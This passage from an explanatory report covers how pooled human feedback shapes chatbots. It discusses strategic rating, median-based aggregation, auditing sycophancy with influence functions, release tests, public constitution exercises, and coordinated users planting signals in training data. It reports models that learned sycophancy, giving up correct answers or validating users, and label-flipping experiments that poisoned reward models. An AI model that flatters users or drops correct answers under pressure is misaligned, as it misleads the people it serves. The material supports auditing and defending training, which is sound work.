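A company can also protect minorities to some extent without knowing who gave which rating. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a reward model that gives each answer a range of scores, which is wider when raters disagree. They then judged each answer by the bottom of its range. Half of their ratings came from people judging helpfulness and half from people judging harmlessness. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving, an ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time, compared with 13% for this more cautious method. The cautious method was slightly worse at recognising the more helpful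 of two ordinary answers (66% correct, compared with 68%).

### When people rate strategically

The examples so far assume that everyone rates sincerely, but pooled training treats consistent choices as strong preferences, so people can gain influence by exaggerating. If everyone in the majority picks flattery every time instead of 62% of the time, the share of flattering answers rises from 51% to 81%. People in the minority already pick candour 95% of the time, so they have little room to exaggerate in response. If they pick it every time, the share of flattering answers falls only to 80%.

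Raters can exaggerate how strongly they prefer an answer without lying about which one they like. They only have to stop hesitating, and a company cannot tell an exaggerator from someone who is sure. The people who care least have the most influence to gain by doing this. Probably few end users rate strategically, but an organised group could.

When everyone chooses with complete consistency, nobody can make their preferences look any stronger, and pooled training gives 80%, the same as random dictatorship. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that in this limit pooled training becomes a strategyproof vote, meaning that nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. The drawback is that only the direction of each preference counts, so the result doesn't reflect how badly flattery hurts the minority, whose loss per person grows from 0.02 to 0.90.

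Their result treats each pair of answers as a separate decision. When three answers compete for the same place, raters can gain by misreporting their preferences, even if only the direction of each preference counts. In the quarrel example, the 60% who like the flattering answer best could pretend to like the tactful answer least. The tactful answer's average win rate would then fall from 70% to 40%, and the flattering answer would win with 60%. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn of this incentive, which has long been known from Borda elections.

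### Taking the median instead of the average

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) examines a method that estimates each rater's preferences and maximises average welfare. In the worst case, one strategic rater can make the outcome almost arbitrarily bad by overstating a preference about a feature that nobody cares about.

Complete protection can also make the chatbot much worse. Any fully strategyproof method can provably do *k* times worse than the best possible chatbot, where *k* is the number of raters. The proof relies on a classic theorem by Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite, which shows that a strategyproof voting rule either always follows one fixed voter or always chooses between the same two options. Either kind of rule can give a bad result, because the fixed voter may disagree with everyone else and both options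 may be worthless.

They therefore propose a method that is only approximately strategyproof, called Pessimistic Median of MLEs. (MLE stands for maximum likelihood estimate, the preference weights that best explain a rater's choices.) It has four steps:

1. Estimate separately how much each rater cares about each feature of an answer, such as warmth or length.
2. Work out a margin of error for each rater's estimates.
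3. For each feature, take the median across raters, allowing for these margins.
4. Choose the chatbot that does best under the least favourable values within the margins.

The median limits the effect of exaggeration because a person who is already above it cannot raise it by giving a higher rating. Suppose five raters value warmth at −2, 0, 1, 2 and 3. If the last rater claims 100 instead, the average rises from 0.8 to 20.2, but the median stays at 1.

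Raters still have some incentive to misreport, because the company only estimates what people want. The most a rater can gain by misreporting shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{d/n}$, where *d* is the number of features and *n* is the number of comparisons per rater, so quadrupling the comparisons halves it. This limit also depends on whether the comparisons cover the full range of answers the chatbot might learn to give.

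If everyone rates honestly, the welfare lost compared with the best chatbot is at most roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

apart from constants and a factor for coverage. More raters reduce the first term but increase the second. To double the number of raters without increasing the second term, the company needs four times as many comparisons from each of them. Paid raters might manage this, but someone who clicks a thumbs-up once a month can't.

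The guarantee also assumes that preferences are linear, that the chatbot can adjust every feature independently, and that the median is close to the average when there are many raters. The last assumption fails in a lopsided population. In the flattery example, the median preference strength is +0.5 but the average is −0.2, so a method based on the median would flatter everyone all the time. This would give the minority the worst possible result, even though the method would resist manipulation.

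### Counting people instead of clicks

Companies can correct some imbalances without a new theory of voting, for example with a simple cap on ratings per person. In the earlier example, where one rater in 100 gave 100 ratings and supplied half the data, a cap of ten would lower that share to 9%. The company would have to discard 90 ratings, and someone with ten accounts could get around the cap.

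In *Whose Preferences?*, Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024) limited how many labels each rater could contribute. They asked raters whether moderators should treat two similar comments about different groups of people alike. In an earlier dataset, people could label as many pairs as they liked, so a few active raters might have supplied most of the labels. The new dataset had 1,000 raters with a fixed quota of 20 pairs each. Opinions still differed between groups of raters. The odds of accepting different treatment of the two comments were about a fifth lower among people who had only finished high school than among people with a bachelor's degree.

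A quota per person still gives more influence to groups with more raters. Lerner and colleagues therefore trained separate models on the labels of different demographic groups and gave each model equal weight. The combination predicted the views of people who belonged to several of these groups better than a single model trained on all labels equally. They suggest that it reduced the influence of groups that had supplied more labels. However, a model trained on one group's labels was usually no better at predicting that group's views than a model trained on another group's labels, so the benefit may not come from capturing distinct views.

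Pollsters use a related correction when some people are more likely to respond than others. In the earlier example where a 48% minority supplied most of the ratings, dividing the number of ratings from each group by that group's response rate would restore the true split. But a company can do this only if the groups differ in something it can observe, such as age or how often they use the chatbot. If people who like flattery are more inclined to click but otherwise look like everyone else, the company can't calculate each group's response rate.

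### Discounting inconsistent raters

Another common-sense remedy is to give less weight to people who contradict themselves. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many ratings do not express a preference, because people answer questions on which they have no opinion or form one on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind.

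The team looked for cases where the same person had rated nearly identical material more than once on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, a dataset of chatbot conversations, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20% of such pairs. One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, where 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, 36% of pairs differed by that much, though the paired prompts were less alike than those in PRISM. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version of the same request.

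In PluriHarms, dropping the least consistent raters changed the average harm rating. If their errors were random, this would only have made the average more precise. The less consistent half of the raters judged prompts to be 13 points less harmful than the more consistent half, and the correlation between inconsistency and harm ratings was −0.65. Removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. A company that did this to reduce noise would also get a stricter standard of harm, perhaps without noticing.

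The finding doesn't show that a stricter standard is the right one, though it may be. Part of the correlation may come from the scale, because someone who rates nearly everything above 95 cannot differ from their own earlier rating by 15 points. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting by consistency would improve a reward model. They also found that age, politics, personality and similar traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a company could not use these traits to screen for it when hiring.

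Inconsistency can also be a sign of a weak preference. In the flattery example, a member of the majority who sees the same two answers twice makes the same choice 53% of the time, and a member of the minority 91%. A filter for consistency would remove the majority, 80% of users, and leave a chatbot that flatters 5% of the time. That would raise total welfare here, because the consistent users also have the most at stake. But if the majority were inconsistent only because the answers were hard to tell apart, the filter would exclude most users for no good reason. Pooled training already gives less weight to inconsistent users, since choices that go both ways largely cancel out.

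Asking some questions twice still helps the company see where its ratings mean little. It can discard all ratings of greetings without losing anything of value. For judgments of harm, it would have to compare the results with and without the inconsistent raters and decide openly which standard it wants.

### The rules on real preferences

Wojtowicz and colleagues calculated what several rules would do for people whose choices they had on record. For each of four datasets, they estimated everyone's preferences and compared random dictatorship, with equal chances for all, to the highest achievable total welfare:

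| People chose between | Average gap between majority and minority | Welfare lost |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who need a kidney | 66 points | 15.7% |
| Chatbot answers | 60 points | 26.0% |
| Recipients of donated food | 52 points | 31.0% |
| Victims in trolley problems | 41 points | 41.8% |

Random dictatorship lost more welfare when people agreed less. In the real data on chatbot answers, the average gap was equivalent to an 80–20 split, as in the flattery example, but random dictatorship kept about three quarters of the achievable welfare. In the example, it leaves people worse off on average than a coin flip, because a small group has an intense preference and a large group has a faint preference the other way. In theory, such a population can make the loss arbitrarily large, but the researchers did not find that pattern in these datasets.

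Like pooled training, random dictatorship left some people in the chatbot dataset worse off than a random choice between answers would have. The team therefore tested a compromise that maximises total welfare without letting anyone fall below a chosen floor. It gives extra weight only to the preferences of people who would otherwise fall below that floor. Raising the floor lowered average welfare, mostly because it meant accommodating a few people with unusual preferences. A company could choose a softer floor, such as requiring that nobody lose more than 5% of the most they could have gained.

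These results were calculated from estimated preferences, not measured in chatbots trained under each rule. They also rely on few choices per person, which matters most for a rule that has to identify which individuals need protection.

### Who chooses the weights

Every alternative to pooling requires someone to choose caps, floors, groups or weights, and these choices can change the chatbot more than any number of ratings. In the flattery example, a company that wanted a flattering chatbot could choose majority vote and say it had followed its users. Pooled training may seem more modest because no engineer decides whose preferences matter.

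As Wojtowicz and colleagues pointed out, however, pooled training has weights too. A company that leaves them unchanged is also making a choice, and is responsible for it. A stated rule at least gives people something definite to dispute. If a company announced that each person counts once and that no group may do worse than under a coin flip, users could ask how it defined the groups, and an auditor could check whether any group did worse. They could also object to the baseline, which alone produced the 50% in the table of five rules. If the company says only that it learns from feedback, critics have to find out what the rule is before they can dispute it.

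## Tracing a model's behaviour back to the feedback

When a chatbot flatters people, an auditor can look for the cause by checking whether the ratings reward flattery, or by estimating which ratings had the most effect on training. The company can also retrain the chatbot without one kind of feedback and check whether the flattery goes away. Testing the finished chatbot can help the company stop a bad version before release, but it doesn't reveal the cause.

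### What the ratings reward

Nobody can read a million ratings, so researchers have built software that describes them in words. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) give a language model pairs of answers, marked with the one people chose, and ask it for rules that might explain each choice, such as preferring the more polite answer. They merge similar rules, have a model apply each one to the pairs, and keep the ones that best reproduce people's choices.

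One rule they tested was to pick the overly long answer. It matched about 57% of people's choices both in PRISM and in Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two chatbots' answers. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this small majority corresponds to a lead of 0.28 points, seven times the lead that produced 98% flattery under strong optimisation in the earlier example.

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) turn each of two competing answers into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtract one list from the other. A small neural network, called a sparse autoencoder, learns to describe each difference with about four of 32 features. The team uses a language model to name the features and discards names that don't fit new examples. A regression then estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being chosen, with length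 held constant.

They applied this to seven public datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers, and found that preferences in different datasets often conflict. On LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. In HH-RLHF, which Anthropic collected from paid raters, complying with a violent or illegal request lowered that chance by 14 points. A company that mixes the two datasets trains on contradictory signals.

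The LMArena finding led to a simple repair. On a safety test where guessing would score 25%, a reward model trained on the votes picked the safe answer only 8.9% of the time. Movva and colleagues reversed the votes on the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, which raised the score to 46.2% with no measurable loss on other tests. They report that the method of Findeis and colleagues had missed this preference.

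Such descriptions can also mislead. In the Community Alignment dataset, mentioning environmental sustainability lowered an answer's chance of being preferred by 34 percentage points. The examples suggest that raters found the topic irrelevant to the question rather than objecting to sustainability itself, and three quarters of them placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. A reward model could still learn to give lower scores to answers that mention sustainability, even when it is relevant.

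Both methods find correlations, and Findeis and colleagues note that several sets of rules may explain the same choices equally well. The features that Movva and colleagues found achieved about two thirds of an ordinary reward model's improvement over guessing, so they leave much unexplained. Ratings reveal preferences only about ways in which the two answers differ. If both answers in every pair flatter the user, no analysis of the choices can show whether people like flattery.

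Sycophancy is especially hard to find because agreeing with someone is often correct. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) checked Chatbot Arena, HH-RLHF and Community Alignment for sycophancy. The preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but many pairs tied, and the largest differences often came where agreement was appropriate. An auditor who counts every agreeable answer as sycophantic will overstate the problem.

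### Which ratings changed the model

A description of the data doesn't show how much any one rating affected training. The direct way to find out is to remove that rating, retrain the model and compare the two versions, but doing this for a million ratings would take a million training runs. Influence functions, a tool from statistics, estimate the effect of removing a rating without retraining.

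Let $\hat\theta$ be the trained model's parameters, *n* the number of ratings, and ℓ(*z*) the training loss on rating *z*, which is large when the model finds that rating surprising. Let *f* be whatever the auditor wants to explain, such as the score the model gives to flattering answers. Removing *z* changes *f* by approximately

$$f(\hat\theta_{-z}) - f(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla f(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(z;\hat\theta)$$

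The last term, the gradient of the loss, measures how strongly the rating pushes each parameter to change. The Hessian, *H*, measures how strongly the data as a whole constrain the parameters, so the same push has less effect where many other ratings oppose the change. The first gradient converts the change in the parameters into a change in *f*. To estimate the effect of giving the rating slightly more weight, the auditor reverses the sign and scales the result. The marginal alignment externality of Wojtowicz and colleagues is a measure of this kind, with people's welfare as *f*.

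The flattery example with a million raters has only one parameter, the score gap between the two answers, and *H* is 0.51 × 0.49, or about 0.25. Removing one vote for flattery lowers the gap by 0.49 / 0.25 / 1,000,000, or about 0.000002. Adding a vote for candour lowers it by about the same amount. Switching one vote does both, so it lowers the gap by 0.000004, which matches the direct calculation.

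In a real reward model, the Hessian is far too large to compute. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) adjusted 42 million parameters of an eight-billion-parameter model, so the full Hessian would have had nearly two quadrillion entries. They used an approximation and compressed each rating's gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes.

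To test the method, they took 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF and reversed about 4% of the labels to favour sycophantic answers. They then used the method to find training labels that made the model worse at predicting 171 comparisons in which the preferred answer was helpful and not sycophantic. The method scored a reversed label as more harmful than an ordinary one 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It did so 80% of the time for labels reversed to favour long answers. Other statistical detectors reached about 60%.

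That is too inaccurate to justify accusing individual raters. If the scores of ordinary and reversed labels follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of the ordinary labels catches only about 31% of the reversed ones. Because ordinary labels are much more common, about seven of every eight flagged labels would be ordinary.

The method is more useful for deciding which labels to check by hand. Min and colleagues used it to search for length bias, then had people review the 100 labels in the original data that seemed most harmful. The reviewers judged 47 of them wrong, compared with 13 of 100 labels chosen at random.

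Computing time is a smaller obstacle than accuracy. Processing 100,000 comparisons took 11.1 hours, and computing the influence scores then took 92 seconds. At the same rate, a dataset as large as Meta's million heart examples would take under five days, though a larger model would need more time. The approximation may become less accurate as models grow. Min and colleagues could not measure its error, because that would require the exact calculation they were trying to avoid.

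Removing the ratings that look harmful doesn't always help much. In *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025) removed the 10% of ratings that looked most harmful from a small dataset and retrained a reward model. Its accuracy rose by at most 1.5 points, which was not statistically significant on 1,000 test comparisons.

Influence functions assume that training has reached a minimum of the loss, but developers usually stop earlier. They also score one example at a time and can miss the combined effect of a group. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) tested them by training small language models with and without the texts that contained a particular fact or grammatical construction. The examples with high influence were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the fact or construction. A rating with a high score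 is therefore worth examining, but the score does not prove that the rating taught the model to flatter.

### When no single rating is responsible

Some unwanted behaviour comes from a limited set of examples. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* describes an open model, OLMo 2 7B, that began to comply with certain harmful requests after DPO training. Goodfire used a probe, a simple detector that reads the model's internal activity, to find the preference pairs responsible. Removing those pairs and retraining the model reduced the behaviour significantly. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and Jaburi (2026) found that such probes perform about as well as influence functions and run more than ten times faster.

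But this approach can fail when a bias is spread thinly over the whole dataset. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, studied OLMo 3, whose developers published its training data and the versions saved after each stage. The researchers asked factual questions that the model answered correctly, then had the user object. The model gave up its correct answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% afterwards.

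The roughly 260,000 preference pairs contained no example of this behaviour. A user corrected a fact in only 11 of them, and in those the model was right to accept the correction. The behaviour came from how the developers had made the pairs. In nearly half of them, a large model had written the preferred answer and a small model the rejected one, and the large model gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as the small one. Training on only these pairs raised the rate to 35%. When Blank and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected answers, it fell to 0.6%.

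Each pair looked harmless, and using a probe to remove up to 60,000 of the most suspicious ones made little difference. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, a report on the Alignment Forum, describes a similar result for fine-tuning data. Fewer than 0.2% of the documents contained the words needed for the phrase "Your feelings are valid", but removing 10% of the documents, chosen by several attribution methods, did not make the model use the phrase less.

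These pairs came from AI models, but a bias shared by users could be just as diffuse. Every user might be slightly more inclined to reward warmth without rewarding anything objectionable. An auditor would then have to test the whole source of feedback, as Blank and colleagues did by training on one kind of pair at a time.

### Training with and without a feedback signal

The most direct evidence comes from training two otherwise identical models, one with the feedback signal and one without it, and comparing their behaviour. Meta made this kind of comparison in its experiment with hearts.

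Researchers can approximate it by comparing the versions of an open model saved before and after preference training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, did this for three models with three tests of sycophancy. The table shows the percentage of sycophantic answers before and after preference training:

| Test | SmolLM3 | OLMo 3 | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer when the user objects | 53 → 48 | 61 → 64 | 51 → 45 |
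| Agrees with the user's stated opinion | 92 → 92 | 80 → 82 | 85 → 92 |
| Validates the user or avoids criticism in personal advice | 77 → 74 | 84 → 88 | 75 → 74 |

Sycophancy rose in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Most of the sycophancy was already there after the models had learned to imitate example answers. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choice of training data may be more to blame than people's preferences.

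Yang and colleagues' result for OLMo 3 is very different from the rise from 12% to 32% that Blank and colleagues measured in the same model. Differences between the tests probably explain much of the gap. Blank and colleagues used a single objection, while Yang and colleagues used up to four increasingly forceful ones. In the longer test, the model often gave in even before preference training, which left less room for a rise. An audit that reports only one test can therefore make the same training stage look harmless or decisive, depending on the test.

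Neither study establishes how much users' clicks affect a commercial chatbot. For OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, AI models supplied or judged most of the preference data. Comparing whole training stages also can't separate the effects of different feedback sources within a stage.

A signal's measured effect can also depend on what else is in the training. In the invented example of OpenAI's three changes, adding one change to the old model produced 0.2% flattery, but removing one from the combination of all three cut flattery from 88% to 12%. An auditor who wants to explain a released model should remove the signal from that model's full training setup rather than add it to an older model's.

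### How large a comparison has to be

Suppose a chatbot trained without thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings gives sycophantic answers to 10% of test prompts, and an auditor wants to know whether adding those ratings raises this to 11%. That increase would mean 10,000 more sycophantic answers for every million similar prompts.

A common standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. If each model gets its own random sample of prompts, the number needed per model is about

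$$\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big(0.10\times0.90+0.11\times0.89\big)}{0.01^2}\approx 14{,}700$$

With 1,000 prompts per model, the test would reliably detect only a rise of about four points or more. If the starting rate were 50% instead of 10%, the auditor would need about 39,000 prompts, because rates near 50% vary more by chance.

Giving both models the same prompts reduces the number needed, because prompts on which they behave alike no longer add noise. If the new model becomes sycophantic on 3% of prompts and stops being sycophantic on 2%, about 3,900 prompts are enough to detect the one-point increase.

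Repetition can make a test weaker than it looks. Blank and colleagues combined 1,000 questions with 11 different objections, which gives 11,000 conversations, but conversations about the same question are not independent observations. If results for the same question had a correlation of 0.3, the 11,000 conversations would provide only as much information as about 2,750 independent ones.

Grading errors also make small changes harder to detect. Auditors usually have a language model decide which answers are sycophantic. If it misses a fifth of the sycophantic answers and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, a true rise of one percentage point is measured as 0.75 points, and the auditor needs about 31,000 separate prompts per model to detect it, instead of 14,700.

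Even an unlimited number of prompts would show only that these two models differ, not that the thumbs data caused the difference. Because training involves chance, two runs on the same data produce different models. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) reports an extreme case in which a model was trained three times on data with 40% of the labels wrong. One run lost no accuracy, one lost 11%, and one collapsed. Ordinary training should vary less, but an auditor has to measure how much.

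The number of runs needed to detect a one-point rise depends on this variation:

| Standard deviation between runs | Training runs with the signal | Training runs without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 6 | 6 |
| 1 point | 17 | 17 |
| 2 points | 64 | 64 |

(The figures assume enough prompts per run to make measurement error negligible.)

If results vary by one point between training runs, the audit takes 34 runs. A company could save money by repeating only the last stage of training or by using smaller models, although a small model may respond differently to the same feedback. Larger effects can be detected with far fewer runs. Meta reported only one version for each weight on hearts, so chance differences between runs might explain the rise of about one point in safety violations, but they are unlikely to explain why goodbyes nearly quadrupled.

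### Tests that approval ratings cannot override

A company deciding whether to release a model can test it directly for sycophancy, without repeated training runs to find the cause. OpenAI promised such tests after withdrawing the GPT-4o update.

The company has to set the limit before it sees the approval ratings, so that they don't override the behavioural test results. The simplest way is to run the behavioural tests first and A/B test only the versions that pass. Managers then never have to weigh a few testers' doubts against the enthusiasm of thousands of users.

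The release rule also needs the right burden of proof. If a company releases a model unless a test finds a significant rise in sycophancy, a small test makes release easier because it is less likely to detect a rise. If the old and new models both score 10% on 1,000 prompts each, the true rate could still have risen by 2.6 percentage points, within the margin of error. A stricter rule would require the company to rule out a rise of more than one point. Even if the new model is no worse than the old one, the company would need to test each on about 14,000 prompts to have an 80% chance of passing.

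A single test can miss a model's tendency to side with users. After preference training, Tülu 3 kept its correct answers more often but also agreed more with users' opinions, so a company that tested only whether it kept its correct answers would have seen an improvement. Some tests don't require a right answer. Yang and colleagues used one that takes a real dispute in which the person telling the story was judged to be in the right, and retells it from the other person's side. A model that absolves whoever is telling the story in both versions is probably just siding with the person asking.

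Companies also have to keep some test prompts in reserve. Suppose 20 candidate models are all sycophantic 10% of the time, and a company tests each on a separate sample of 1,000 prompts. The lowest measured rate will typically be about 8.2%, purely by luck. If the company then tests that model on the reserved prompts, the rate will probably be close to 10%.

Standard tests can still miss harm aimed at a few users, as they did in the experiments with gullible simulated users. To find it, testers have to vary who the user appears to be, including what the chatbot remembers about them. Comparing results on real and internal conversations can also help. Meta treats it as a warning when its reward model's results on the two differ widely.

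### What outsiders can check

Anyone with access to a chatbot can test whether it is sycophantic, and can compare a new version with an old one while both are available. Finding the cause takes much more access. Yang and colleagues point out that they could not have compared training stages or analysed the training data, the two parts of their study, with only a model's final parameters. Outsiders don't have even the final parameters of most commercial chatbots.

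Privacy is an obstacle because a rating often comes with a personal conversation. But a company could run a method like that of Movva and colleagues on its own data and publish only the list of features, with how common each is and how strongly users reward it. Outsiders would have to trust that the company had analysed the right data, unless an independent assessor checked this inside the company. Deleting old conversations protects users but can make it impossible to repeat the training later.

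The audits that companies have published cover only parts of this:

- Meta has published a with-and-without comparison, its experiment with hearts.
- OpenAI has described the release tests that missed GPT-4o's sycophancy.
- Goodfire's *Predictive data debugging* examines public preference datasets, including the one behind OLMo 3. Training on them improved general performance but made models less robust to certain harmful requests. *Where do LLM values come from*, a study of OLMo 3's training stages, likewise found that DPO made the model less safe.

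The public datasets contain the choices of paid raters, volunteers and AI models, not the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that a commercial chatbot learns from.

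## Public and collective control over feedback

An audit can show how feedback changed a chatbot, but people outside the company still can't do much about the result. Researchers, companies and lawmakers have tried four ways of giving them some control:

| Approach | Who decides | What binds the company |
|---|---|---|
| Public input on the rules | A sample of the public advises, and the company decides | Its own promises |
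| Organised users | Members decide what data to supply | Nothing, unless it signs a contract |
| Disclosure and data rights | Lawmakers set the duties, and each user decides about their own data | The law |
| Better feedback questions | The company writes the question, and users answer it | Nothing |

Each can fail because few people take part, because a well-organised group captures the process, or because the company ignores the outcome.

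### Asking the public about the rules

AI companies write documents that describe how their models should behave. In Constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic, a language model uses a list of written principles to choose between answers, and its choices replace some of the ratings people would otherwise give. A single principle can therefore affect far more comparisons than any one rater.

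In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, let members of the public write such a list. The team recruited 1,002 US adults who matched the population in age, gender, income and region (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*). They could not match for race, and they screened out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI. Participants proposed rules and voted on one another's through Polis, an online platform for large group discussions. They cast 38,252 votes, about 38 each. The team cut the 1,127 statements to 275 by removing those that were duplicate, irrelevant, offensive or unclear.

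To choose among these, the team used a measure that protects minorities. Polis sorted the participants into two groups, A and B, according to how they had voted. Each statement's score was

$$P(\text{agree} \mid A) \times P(\text{agree} \mid B)$$

and the cut-off was 0.723, or roughly 85% support in each group. Suppose group A makes up nine tenths of the participants. A rule that 90% of A and 40% of B support has 85% support overall, but it scores only 0.36 and fails. The same protection could let an organised minority block rules, if its members voted so alike that the software treated them as a separate group.

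Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) has 75 principles. About half of its ideas overlapped with the principles Anthropic was using for Claude. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and more often described what a chatbot should do than what it should avoid.

Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their principles. They scored almost the same in mathematics (85.6% for the public's model and 85.2% for the other) and general knowledge (72.3% and 72.4%). The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. When asked whether the Moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence, while the other model refused to answer. However, its answers to opinion questions matched Americans' answers less closely, by two or three percentage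 points across the political spectrum, probably because it declined such questions more often. The researchers had no direct way to measure how closely either model followed its principles.

The experiment had little visible effect on the product. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added one principle from this research, on respect for disability rights. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), the much longer document that replaced the list, acknowledges contributions from Anthropic colleagues and external reviewers. Anthropic has also consulted philosophers, clergy, lawyers and others, whose views it hopes "might inform" the constitution. According to *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, the document ranks Anthropic's instructions above those of businesses that use Claude, and businesses' instructions above users' requests. Lawfare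 pointed out that it is unclear whether outside reviewers will have any real authority to change the constitution.

OpenAI ran an international exercise of about the same size on its Model Spec, described in *Collective alignment* (2025). About 1,000 people living in 19 countries took part. A third of the participants lived in the United States, and all could read English. Each person ranked four possible answers to each of five to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and explained their choices, without reading the Spec. OpenAI then had a language model rank the same answers according to the Spec.

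People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. This figure may overstate their agreement with the Spec, because OpenAI had trained the ranking model on human preference data, which probably influenced how it interpreted the rules. Disagreements were most common over political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

OpenAI turned these disagreements into proposals in two ways. In one, a language model suggested changes to the Spec and tested whether they brought the rankings closer to people's own. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals, inferring that people wanted the chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method had missed. The second method would not work for a much larger group, because no researcher could read all the responses.

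OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the company clarified that its models may write political content for broad audiences, but did not accept proposals to allow erotica for adults or political content tailored to particular people. OpenAI said the participants had judged individual answers without having to consider wider risks, such as mass political persuasion. That is a reasonable objection to treating their votes as final, but OpenAI also never asked them about the finished proposals or gave them a chance to weigh those risks.

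OpenAI has since said, in *Our approach to the Model Spec*, that it is investing in such exercises, but the company itself still revises the document. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the autumn 2026 version with the previous one and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

The main weakness of these exercises is that the companies chose the questions and could reject the answers. The samples were also not fully random, but that is a smaller problem. A random sample of a thousand people, though a tiny fraction of a chatbot's users, estimates public support to within about three percentage points, which is more accurate than a million clicks from people who chose to click. An organised group also finds it hard to dominate a sample that it can't choose to join.

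### Organised users

Users can also try to change a model without the company's cooperation. In 2023 Moritz Hardt and colleagues developed a theory of "algorithmic collective action", in which users coordinate the data they supply so that a model learns something they want. *Test-Time Collective Action* (2026) summarises two strategies they studied, planting a signal in the data and erasing one.

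To plant a signal, members might all add the same unusual character to their résumés and label them with the job category they want. A model trained on these résumés learns to associate the character with the category. If a share α of the training data comes from the group, and a share ξ of everyone else's data already contains the signal, a simplified version of Hardt and colleagues' result puts the group's success rate at no less than

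$$1 - \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,\xi$$

for a model that fits its data perfectly. If the group supplies 1% of the data and the character appears in 0.1% of other résumés, success is at least 90%. If it appears in 1% of them, the guarantee falls to 1%. A small group can therefore have a large effect where few other people supply relevant data, as with ratings on rare topics.

More than one group may try to influence the same model, and their efforts can interfere with each other. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (Karan, Karahalios and colleagues, 2025) tested this with two groups trying to influence a language model that sorts résumés. Each group inserted a character every 20 words. The success rate of a group that succeeded almost every time on its own could fall to about 25% when another group acted too.

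Some of these conflicts were accidental. In one case, the groups wanted different job categories and used different characters, but the software that splits text into units for the model treated the characters as the same. One group then needed nearly twice as many members as the other to succeed. With another pair of characters, the groups sometimes helped each other when few people took part. When both groups wanted the same category, they lost little by using different characters.

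The same team also tested how groups change what other people see. Groups of 10, 20 or 50 users of a film recommendation system gave ten films the highest or lowest rating, and the team measured how often those films then appeared in the top ten recommendations of all users in the test set. Larger groups had more effect, and pushing films out of the top ten was easier than getting them in. When one group promoted films and another demoted different ones, they hindered each other, even though their members had very different tastes. The measure covered members and non-members together, so it doesn't show how many non-members received worse recommendations.

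*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) examined these side effects more directly. In simulations with a music streaming service's recommendation model, fans placed a little-known artist's song at carefully chosen points in their own playlists. Groups that controlled less than 0.01% of the training data could get the song up to 40 times as many recommendations as songs that appeared equally often in the data. Recommendations of other songs stayed largely the same, and the losses were spread over many artists. Unlike promoting one song, changing a chatbot's tone would affect most users.

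In the earlier example, 51% of a million raters preferred flattery. If 20,000 new raters all chose the candid answer, the vote would be tied and, under strong optimisation, flattery would fall from 98% to 50%. This would help the people whom flattery harms, but another 20,000 people could restore the flattery just as easily, and neither group would have to represent anyone but its own members.

Coordinated campaigns also differ in whether their members rate honestly. A campaign that encourages people to report flattery they dislike gives the company accurate information about those people, though not about users in general. One that asks people to misreport their preferences deceives the company, even if the cause is good. Karan and colleagues object to treating all coordinated users as "attackers", because some may be correcting a biased system. A company that filters out coordinated ratings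 may not be able to tell honest campaigns from deceptive ones.

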